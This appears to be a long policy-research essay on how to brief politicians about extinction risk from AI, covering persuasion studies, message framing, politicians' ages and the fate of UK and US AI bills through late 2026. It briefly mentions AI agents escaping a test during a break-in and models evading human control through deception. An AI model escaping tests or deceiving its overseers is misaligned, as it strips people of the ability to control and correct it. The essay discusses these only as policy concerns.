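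Outside briefers may still be worth using. The main comparison was between one staffer and one campaigner, who may have differed in skill as well as position. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he held the original briefings himself, so the successful staffer was apparently one of the researchers. The bills were also well advanced, and most legislators know roughly what they think about veterans. AI risk is newer to them, which leaves more room for information to change their minds. But advocates should take seriously the possibility that a politician will discount an argument from a campaigner that she would believe from her own staff.

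Officials can also misread the evidence they accept. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 162 people at development bank workshops, including government officials, aid workers and researchers. Participants estimated the effects of aid programmes, saw study results, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Researchers were not significantly less biased than officials, but officials started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

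If the same habits apply to AI, politicians will give too little weight to warnings of extinction because they are such bad news. This is a guess, because disappointment about an aid programme is very different from fear of death, and Hjort and colleagues found little sign of such a bias among Brazilian officials. The finding about uncertainty probably carries over better, because people easily take a p(doom) too literally. Vivalt and Coville found that people handled uncertainty better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a statistical range. A p(doom) has no sample, so the briefer has to say plainly that nobody knows how likely extinction is.

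*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment that did concern AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed American state legislators different material about AI policy. Compared with an email that only introduced the organisation, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The stories were about, for example, competition with China or a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The result suggests that a good story in a cold email gets at least as much interest as a fact sheet. It doesn't show whether the legislators believed what they read, and the examples have little to do with extinction.

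Together, these experiments suggest that a briefing can probably change what some officials believe and do, but the effects are modest and depend on who gives the briefing. A true persuasion rate of 48.5% would be far higher than any effect they found. The most likely explanation is that many of ControlAI's signatories already leaned towards regulating AI and needed only a reason and a request.

### Extinction first, or jobs first?

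Advocates disagree about whether to mention extinction to politicians. Some would instead talk about lost jobs, harm to children or terrorism, and hope that laws against those dangers also restrain superintelligence.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, thinks avoiding the subject is a mistake. He argues that people notice when advocates push a concern they consider secondary, and stop trusting them. He adds that laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to move politicians gradually from smaller worries to larger ones. He recalls dinners where people "concerned about AI" cautiously brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out, perhaps within three years.

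The officials who have dinner with Soares are probably not typical, so ControlAI's record is better evidence than this story. Its briefers talk openly about extinction, and dozens of politicians have signed anyway. García Martínez also thinks advocates who believe in the risk have a duty to be candid, and tells them that hiding it helps nobody. But no similar group has spent sixteen months briefing British politicians about jobs and children instead, so we can't know whether a softer pitch would have done better or worse.

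The case against leading with extinction rests on research with the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their lives.

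Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize voters, which is a different task from briefing a politician. A voter gives a message a few seconds, but a politician who has agreed to a meeting will listen to a chain of reasoning. Events have also partly contradicted their paper. In September 2026 a warning of extinction frightened Congress within days, though by November voters cared more about data centres, as one would expect from the paper.

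Their third explanation may also be out of date. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion because people remembered Hiroshima and the other cities bombed in the Second World War. In 2025 there was no comparable AI event to remember. Since July 2026 people have had the Hugging Face break-in, although it killed nobody.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI as they listened. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in, which most participants had not heard. Both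 liberals and conservatives then found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified.

The August script differed in other ways too. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it used the word "dehumanizing" instead of the claim that AI makes people dumber. Focus groups are also small. But the difference between conservatives and liberals is a warning for ControlAI, whose briefings open with a list that includes Altman and Amodei. With a conservative politician, a briefer could open with the break-in, then present the list with the scientists first.

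Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding is only about individuals. A parliament has limited time and staff, so it could still neglect one danger for the other even if its members worry about both.

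Whether an advocate should talk plainly about extinction or focus on nearer harms depends partly on what the advocate wants. In the first round of tests, Engagious found that people supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only these policies could probably win support without mentioning extinction. But none of them would stop anyone from building superintelligence. A politician whose concern is jobs has no obvious reason to vote for a permanent ban, and may decide that money for retraining is enough. Soares is right that she needs to hear the actual reason for a ban or a treaty if she is to support one.

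An advocate can speak plainly without beginning with extinction. Soares objects to hiding the main concern, and an advocate who starts with the break-in and reaches extinction twenty minutes later isn't hiding it. Connecting the two is harder. A politician who has just heard about agents escaping a test may reasonably conclude that companies should build more secure tests, and the advocate then has to explain why those tests might not contain a system much more capable than the people who built them.

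## Does a politician's age matter?

At 76, the hypothetical Senator Marsh would be older than most of her colleagues, but not unusually old. The median senator was 64 when the current Congress began in January 2025, three years older than in 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Ages of members of the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. About a quarter of all members of Congress are over 70. NBC News counted 24 members aged 80 or over, 13 of whom were running again (Nitzberg, 2026, *Congress has two dozen lawmakers 80 or older*).

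The November elections brought in many new members without making the Senate much younger. According to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026), seven House Democrats lost their primaries, nearly all to younger challengers. But Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026) quotes a New York Times finding that the new Senate will be less than a year younger, on average, than the last one was at its start. Returning senators were already old and have aged two years since then.

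### How years turn into power

Some of the politicians with the most influence over AI are older still, though not all of them. These are their ages in early December 2026:

| Politician | Position | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President of the United States | 80 |
| Narendra Modi | Prime Minister of India | 76 |
| Chuck Schumer | Senate majority leader from January | 76 |
| Vladimir Putin | President of Russia | 74 |
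| Xi Jinping | President of China | 73 |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | 68 |
| Hakeem Jeffries | Leader of the House Democrats | 56 |
| Mike Johnson | Current Speaker of the House | 54 |

The chair of a congressional committee largely decides which bills it considers and whom it calls to testify, and parties usually give the job to one of the committee's longest-serving members. In Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026), the political scientist James Curry says members have a reason to keep running because they gain power the longer they stay. Nearly 6 in 10 adults told CNN in July that having so many members over 70 was a major problem, but Curry notes that voters tend to re-elect older incumbents anyway.

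When a chamber changes hands, the new majority's senior member on each committee normally becomes its chair. Republicans limit their committee leaders to six years, but Democrats don't. *Congress needs a Succession Plan*, by Leadership Now Project, an advocacy group that wants younger leaders, found that many of the House Democrats in line for these jobs were 20 to 30 years older than their committee's average member. On the Financial Services Committee, the senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, was 87 and the Republican chair, French Hill, was 68. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the elections that brought in younger members will probably also give some committees older chairs.

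One of them could be Bernie Sanders, who is 85. AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership and Health Care Committees of Jurisdiction* (2026), a guide from an association of hip and knee surgeons, lists him as the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education and labour, so by custom he is next in line to lead it. The leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, are younger. Its chair, Ted Cruz, is 55, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, is 68.

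On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader by secret ballot over Chris Van Hollen, who is 67 (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Schumer was 72 when he began organising the Senate's AI briefings in 2023. From January he will decide which AI bills reach the Senate floor, so what he heard about extinction three years ago could affect which bills get a vote in 2027.

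### Do minds close with age?

To test properly whether older people are less open to changing their minds, researchers have to challenge the opinions of people of all ages in the same way. Early research instead asked the same people for their opinions years apart. Older people's opinions had usually changed less, which seemed to support the common assumption that they are less open. But people can also keep an opinion for decades because nobody challenges it.

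In *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998), Visser and Krosnick reported a 1996 telephone survey of 1,511 American adults. The survey described one imaginary country invading another and asked whether the US military should intervene. It then asked people whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would. Willingness to change fell with age until about 60, then rose again.

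An earlier survey of 1,113 people in the San Francisco area showed the same pattern. Interviewers asked about four policies on race, such as laws against discrimination in housing, and argued briefly against each answer. The youngest and oldest people were the most likely to change at least one answer. Some might have changed their answers just to please the interviewer, but the pattern remained when Visser and Krosnick accounted for how much each person cared about being accepted by others.

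Their third study is the closest to a briefing on AI. In the winter of 1995–96, they asked 505 people in Ohio whether global warming would be good, bad or neither. They also took each person through its possible effects on things like sea levels, rainfall and food, either before or after the question, without arguing for a conclusion. Those who considered the effects first were more likely to call global warming bad, and the exercise had the largest effect on the youngest and the oldest. So older people at that time responded well to being asked to think about a distant and unfamiliar danger.

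The late rise in openness varied in size. The equation for the United Nations question implies that an 80-year-old was only two or three percentage points more likely to change than a 60-year-old. For the questions about race, openness was lowest at around 50, and the same calculation implies that an 80-year-old was more than ten points more likely to change than a 50-year-old. Some earlier studies that followed people over time found no late rise. One of these, which Krosnick co-wrote, attributed an apparent rise to the oldest people giving less consistent answers.

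Visser and Krosnick suggest that older people may also be open to persuasion because they become worse at thinking of counterarguments as their mental skills decline. If that is why an 80-year-old politician agrees with an advocate, a lobbyist may later change his mind again.

A bigger difficulty for advocates is that most people in these surveys had no political power, and power seems to make people harder to persuade. Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, showed a message against the death penalty to 1,449 Americans who had been neutral or in favour of it. Middle-aged men changed their views least, partly because they were more likely to spend most of their working time supervising others, and men who did this changed their views less than men who did not. Bosses come to share other people's expectation that they will be firm.

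Most men have given up that role by 78, which may help explain why they are open to persuasion again, but a senator of 78 has more power than ever. Eaton and colleagues note that politics may be an exception to their finding that power peaks in middle age, because senators are so old. Older politicians may therefore stay as stubborn as they were at 55, though no one seems to have tested this. Among women, holding power at work made no clear difference to how easily they were persuaded, a result Eaton and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. If it holds up, Marsh might be easier to persuade than a man in the same job.

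Politicians should also be easier to persuade on this subject because few have a public position on superintelligence. A politician who has defended a position on abortion for forty years would suffer politically for abandoning it, but most politicians could accept the argument about AI without reversing themselves. They would be forming a first opinion, and I can find nothing in this research to suggest that people lose the ability to do that at 70.

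### Do older politicians neglect the future?

An 80-year-old politician may not live to see the results of a policy that takes thirty years to work, so he might care less about it. But younger politicians have more elections ahead of them, which could make them care more about the next one.

*Old and Young Politicians* (Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, 2019) found evidence of the second effect in nearly 23,000 Italian mayoral terms between 1998 and 2014. Towns that elect young mayors may differ from those that don't, so the paper compared older and younger mayors of the same town, and repeated the analysis for close elections, where either candidate could easily have won.

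Average spending over a mayor's term did not depend on age, but its timing did. Younger mayors raised investment by about 7 euros per resident in the year before an election, compared with an average of 78 euros a year. Older mayors were less likely to do this. The difference appeared when mayors could run again, which suggests that younger mayors spent more to win votes. In VoxEU's *Does a politician's age matter for policy?*, the same economists conclude that the difference comes from ambition, because if younger mayors were simply more patient, they would invest more in every year of the term.

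Advocates may find this encouraging, since a politician who thinks less about the next election may be freer to support an unpopular safety law. But the study's older mayors averaged 54, so the finding may not apply to politicians who are 80. Building a road before an election is also less serious than ignoring a danger to everyone.

At first sight, evidence from Brazil seems to favour young politicians. *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) studied Amazon municipalities where a candidate from the youngest fifth narrowly won or lost the election for mayor. Where the young candidate won, yearly deforestation was about 74% lower than the average rate, with no significant loss of local income. Young mayors also spent a larger share of the budget on education and left fewer debts for later.

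Dahis and colleagues conclude that young mayors did better because they belonged to a new generation, which had learned more about climate change at school. If the reason were that they had longer to live, electing a 50-year-old over a 60-year-old should also help, but the study found no significant effect from electing whichever candidate was younger. The oldest mayors, those above about 55, were also not clearly worse than the others.

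The generational explanation is a guess supported by indirect tests, and the result may not hold everywhere. *IMPACTOS DE PREFEITOS ELEITOS NA GOVERNANCA AMBIENTAL* used a similar method in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais and found that having a mayor aged 35 or younger had no significant effect on environmental results. But if the generational explanation is right, the older mayors lacked knowledge, which supports teaching older politicians. Nobody now in Congress learned about misalignment at school, so the younger members have no such head start on AI.

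Whether extinction from AI is a long-term problem depends on how fast AI improves. An 80-year-old American man can expect to live about eight more years. If AI kills everyone by the end of the decade, as Jacob Coxon's colleagues fear it could, it would kill most of today's 80-year-olds too. An older politician would have to care about a danger forty years away for other people's sake, as many do for their grandchildren's.

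For older politicians, limited attention may be a bigger problem than impatience. Curry says older members of Congress spend more time on matters like Medicare, pensions and elder care, whatever kind of district they represent. An older senator may care a great deal about the future but have little time for AI because their schedule is full of meetings on these other issues.

### Do they understand the technology?

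Older people use AI less. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. The figures have surely risen since, and they cover the general public, not politicians specifically. Politicians of any age have staff who can use a chatbot for them.

Using AI also teaches people little about the argument for existential risk. A student can write essays with a chatbot every day without learning about misalignment. And people aged 55 and over did well in Bryson Gillette's 2025 test of knowledge about what AI can do.

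The January 2026 review of Congress gives no sign that older members lag behind. It named 21 members who took human-level AI seriously, and six of them were 70 or over: Sanders, Richard Blumenthal, Don Beyer, Brad Sherman, Mike Rounds and Bill Foster. That is 29%, slightly more than that age group's share of Congress. None of the seven members who saw AI mainly as a race with China was 70 or over. The numbers are small and the method is rough, but the results count against the idea that only the young can follow the subject. Training seems to matter more than age here. Foster, a former physicist, is 71 and may understand the subject better than anyone else in Congress.

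Staff can fill some of the gaps in a politician's knowledge when they have time. They can explain what an AI agent is, read a technical report and point out what a lobbyist has left out, but they can't give a senator the conviction to raise misalignment with her party's leaders.

A few politicians are so impaired that briefing them would achieve nothing. Brennan Center's *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026) describes an 81-year-old representative who had missed months of votes and was living in an assisted living facility with "dementia issues", and a 90-year-old senator who seemed confused at a committee meeting and had to be told how to vote. But advocates should judge this by the individual rather than by age. Curry points out that some older lawmakers keep improving while others decline, and that some of the most productive recent Congresses were also among the oldest.

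### Four people who learned late

**Bernie Sanders** first worried about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if AI makes workers more productive, they should get a 32-hour week. The following month, aged 83, he told the technology site Gizmodo that he had spoken that day to a very knowledgeable person, whom he did not name, who feared that people would lose control of AI. He called this a doomsday scenario that concerned some people in the industry. In November he discussed AI in public with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. By January 2026 he had said that the "science fiction fear of AI running the world" was less outrageous than people had thought. That September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence and invited Hinton to brief the Senate.

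Sanders was already repeating the warning four months before he appeared with Hinton, so several conversations probably persuaded him, not Hinton alone. He also didn't have to give up anything he believed. He has accused billionaires of endangering ordinary people for most of his career, and the argument gave him another reason to think so. This fits Zelizer's finding that briefings mainly persuade legislators whose politics already incline them to agree. His case shows that a man in his eighties can accept a new and strange idea, but we can't infer much from it about whether a senator who admires the AI companies would.

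**Don Beyer**, a Virginia Democrat and former car dealer, studied the technical side in much more depth. In 2022, at 72, he began working toward a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, starting with the undergraduate prerequisites. He was still enrolled at 75. Beyer argues that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because "one in a 1000 happens", though he doesn't claim that extinction is likely. He also distrusts reassurance from people who dismiss the risk, including those who say someone can always unplug the machine.

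Beyer shows that a working politician in his seventies can learn how these systems are built, but it takes years of evening study, which almost none of his colleagues will attempt. An advocate can't hope to teach a politician as much in 45 minutes. Members like Beyer are valuable partly because their colleagues can ask questions of someone who isn't promoting a campaign.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, began learning about AI in his early nineties. In a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, published shortly before he turned 95, he recalled almost skipping a session on AI at a conference about three years earlier. He stayed when the speaker began by describing a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go, and he then spent years discussing AI with experts. He warned in the essay that an AI might misread its instructions and produce results that nobody intended,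 which is close to the second step of the argument for existential risk.

In 2021 Henry Kissinger published *The Age of AI* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. A few weeks before his death in November 2023, aged 100, he and Graham Allison wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China should begin talks on limiting AI's dangers. He drew on his experience of nuclear arms control, which few younger people have. But Kissinger had been out of office since 1977, so he had time for long conversations and didn't have to worry about losing votes. He also learned much of what he knew from people who had made fortunes in technology. Someone in their nineties can evidently learn the subject, but what they believe will depend partly on who teaches them.

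Advocates' favorite example is Ronald Reagan. On 10 October 1983, at 72, he watched a tape of *The Day After*, ABC's film about a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In November he received a Pentagon briefing on the plans for nuclear war, and in his memoirs he compared it to the film. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

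Historians disagree about how much the film had to do with this. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer argues that the film, the briefing and a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviets in November all helped to change Reagan's policy in these months. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons back decades. Reagan had already proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, and in April 1982 he had said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. His secretary of state was also pressing him to talk to the Soviets well before he saw the film, and an election was coming. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has called it a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty.

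The diary suggests a more modest effect. Reagan concluded from the film that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure nuclear war never happened, both of which he already believed. The film probably made an old fear more vivid a few weeks before he saw the real war plans, so he may have listened to the Pentagon differently. That would still matter a great deal in a president. But he already knew that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, whereas an older politician who hears about superintelligence may have no earlier fear to revive.

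All four are famous because they learned, and nobody writes articles about older politicians who forget what they were told in a briefing. We therefore can't use these four to estimate how often older politicians learn.

### Little time left, but power now

The obvious objection to teaching older politicians is that they will soon die or leave office. By August, five House members had died during the current Congress, four of them aged 70 or over. One was Gerry Connolly. In December 2024 House Democrats chose him over Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as their senior member on the Oversight Committee. He was 74 and had recently announced that he had cancer, and she was 35. Axios' *What to know about the oldest members of Congress* (2025) reports that he died the following May. An advocate who had spent that winter explaining superintelligence to Connolly would have had to start again with his successor,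 and Connolly's staff would have been looking for other jobs.

But Connolly was unlucky even for his age. An average American man of 80 has roughly a one in eight chance of dying within two years, and senators are richer and have better doctors than most people. A large majority of the oldest members who won in November will serve throughout the next Congress.

The timing of decisions about AI matters more. A 37-year-old who enters the Senate in January could serve for forty years, but it may take him fifteen or more to lead an important committee. If superintelligence is at least twenty years away, he will be one of the people in charge when it arrives, and educating him is more worthwhile. If it could come within five years, as some researchers at Anthropic fear, he will probably still depend on older colleagues to give his bills a hearing.

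Another advantage of politicians who aren't running again is that the industry can't threaten them with its election fund. However, most announce their retirement near the end of their time in office. Roll Call counted nearly two dozen members of Congress aged 70 or over who were leaving after this year, including Nancy Pelosi, Dick Durbin and Mitch McConnell. They now have about a month left in office, and McConnell was away from the Senate for much of the summer after a fall and pneumonia.

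A senator starting a last term has years of that freedom. Ed Markey, who is 80, faced a 47-year-old challenger in September and kept his seat, so he has until January 2033. Sanders has until January 2031. Either could privately decide not to run again and vote accordingly. House members have only two years, and age can make them more anxious about the next election because younger rivals now campaign against their age. John Larson, a 78-year-old representative from Connecticut, lost his primary that way to a 47-year-old challenger.

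A politician's freedom from voters helps an advocate only if the politician is convinced of the danger from AI. Trump can't win a third term and has about two years left, but he called the danger a hoax. Xi has no term limit, and at 73 he could still be deciding China's AI policy long after Trump leaves office.

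## Do politicians who accept the argument get anything done?

Politicians who accept the argument that AI poses an existential risk have so far produced a respected testing institute, some debates and a growing number of bills. A few American states have also passed AI safety laws, but none of these would stop a company from building superintelligence.

Suppose the hypothetical Senator Marsh decides to act after all. Someone has to champion her bill for months, and it may have to be her. Lawyers have to be able to defend its text. A committee has to take it up, and the chair can decline. The majority leader then has to find time for it on the Senate floor, where opponents can usually block a bill that fewer than 60 of the 100 senators support. The House has to pass the same text. If the president vetoes it, only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. If it becomes law, the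 president's appointees will decide how strictly to enforce it.

The members Amram counted as taking catastrophic risk seriously are too few to pass a bill alone. Even if they all voted together, they would be 18 votes short of 60 in the Senate and 98 short of a majority in the House. But members vote for many bills they haven't studied, because their leaders or trusted colleagues support them. Convincing the people who set the agenda may therefore matter more than convincing a large number of members.

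### Two heads of government

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from 2022 to 2024, did set the agenda. On 24 May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June he put Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In a speech that October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and said humanity could lose control of AI completely. He called this an extreme and unlikely case and told people not to lose sleep over it.

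On 1 and 2 November he held a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. All this happened within six months of the meeting in May.

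Sunak chose not to pass a law, though. In the same October speech he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. His party lost power in July 2024. The new Labour government kept the institute but put off the binding regulation it had promised for the companies developing the most powerful models.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has outlasted two prime ministers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, praises its work but finds that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to a new model before release. The report lists ten gaps in the country's protection, including the lack of any power to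 restrict or halt a model. Sunak had a large majority in the Commons and could have tried to close these gaps.

His summit also lost its original purpose as other countries took it over. At the Paris meeting in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Joe Biden did issue binding rules. On 30 October 2023, aged 80, he signed Executive Order 14110, which used a Korean War law to make companies tell the government when they trained very powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of the models to worry about includes those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which is close to the fourth step of the argument, though the order doesn't mention extinction.

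Biden may have had other dangers in mind. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him plenty more to worry about. Officials can evidently write a fairly exact version of the argument into an order without the president having studied it.

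Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. It had lasted less than fifteen months. His administration kept the testing body that Biden had set up in the Commerce Department, but renamed it. So the testers survived a change of government in both countries. A new government may be more willing to keep testers than rules because it can use testers for its own purposes, whereas rules restrain companies it wants to grow.

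### What became of Britain's "kill switch"

Ordinary members of Parliament can't set up an institute, but they can get a subject debated. lgonza credits ControlAI with leading the push for the two House of Lords debates on superintelligence, and reports that a Commons committee then approved another in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without making binding decisions. A minister must reply to such debates, but they can't change the law.

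New clause 12 (NC12), a proposed amendment to a government bill on cyber security, could have got something done. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent also signed it.

The clause dealt with emergencies in which an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers could then have ordered the shutdown of the system, or of the data centre running it. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse, and the minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Every six months, the government would have reported on possible causes of such an emergency, including AI that could "escape human oversight". However, the clause said only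 that regulations "may" create the shutdown powers, so a reluctant government could have accepted the clause and never created them.

The Bill ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended in April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), the government carried it over and reintroduced it on 14 May. On 3 June, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) still listed the clause as not considered.

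MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, along with more than a dozen other new clauses on subjects including supermarkets and Chinese components. In the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel says he had been sitting there for two hours before his turn came. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs then voted on three amendments, about foreign technology, hostile states and fair trials abroad, and the government defeated each by at least 84 votes. MPs never voted on NC12, and the Bill left the Commons without it.

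There was time for a vote that afternoon. In Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), the Conservative spokeswoman, Julia Lopez, complains that she has never known a minister in such a rush, with three hours of protected time left. Sobel would almost certainly have lost, and a government backbencher who forces a vote annoys the ministers he is trying to persuade, so he may have thought it better to keep talking to them. The campaign had 93 supporters at Westminster and got a text onto the floor of the House, but could get it no further.

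The argument continued when the Bill moved to the Lords. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that parliamentarians complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that peers revived the idea of a kill switch in early September and called it a "vital safety net".

The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill from Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government also rejected this as the wrong approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence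 ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

The government's objection to the switch is valid but limited. Nearly all the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so a foreign company could still build superintelligence even if Parliament passed every law ControlAI wants. But a shutdown power would help against a rogue system running in a British data centre, and the objection is a reason to have a treaty as well as a switch.

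By October, the government had said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore strengthening the same Bill against emerging AI risks, including loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had hurried the Bill through the Commons in June, now promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, considers it far more sweeping. If a British energy company used a foreign model, Smith argues, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect it, require tests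 and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith opposes the clause, partly because it might delay Britain's access to new models, so this may be the most alarming interpretation. The clause would still go further than what NC12's supporters had won in June, though it isn't a shutdown power. NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026) expects the Bill to become law in early 2027.

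### Congress after the alarm

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, many politicians in Washington championed the issue, but they had very little time to act. The House had four working days left before the elections, and Solender found that its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

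Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Such a committee could help, because AI falls under several existing committees that rarely act together. Some members disliked the idea because it would intrude on their own committees' territory, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to pursue it. House select committees investigate and make recommendations, but they usually lack the power to send bills to the floor. Gallego's committee might therefore teach its members a great deal but still depend on existing committees, including some whose members objected to it, to advance its proposals.

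In eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), Johnson defends waiting by saying that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Trump also framed AI as a race when he wrote that the only guardrail it needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The Pentagon was just as dismissive. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough, the Korea Daily reports. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. It had labelled the company a supply chain risk and moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers, so Michael was unlikely to take alarming statements from Anthropic's staff at face value.

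Senate Republicans were more interested. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. This was a striking change for Cruz, who in 2025 had championed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. The Senate rejected that ban by 99 votes to 1. The new bill had two of the supporters it most needed, a committee chair and the man who controlled the Senate floor, but its text was still unpublished in mid-September.

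The Sanders–Casar bill had a text but no such supporters. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports its launch on 23 September, when the House was already due to be away campaigning. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI.

Three narrower proposals had appeared by 4 December, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

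- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for what their models do unintentionally to others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

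None of them is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January, it would not fully apply until the middle of 2028. That could be too late if Coxon's former colleagues are right about the end of the decade. Every bill now before Congress will lapse when the session ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Politicians who accept the argument will have friendlier leaders, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, said in September that Congress needed to "act urgently" and promised to make AI a priority. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, wanted it to be one of the party's top priorities in the new Congress. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate, said that "Congress must" act if Trump did not.

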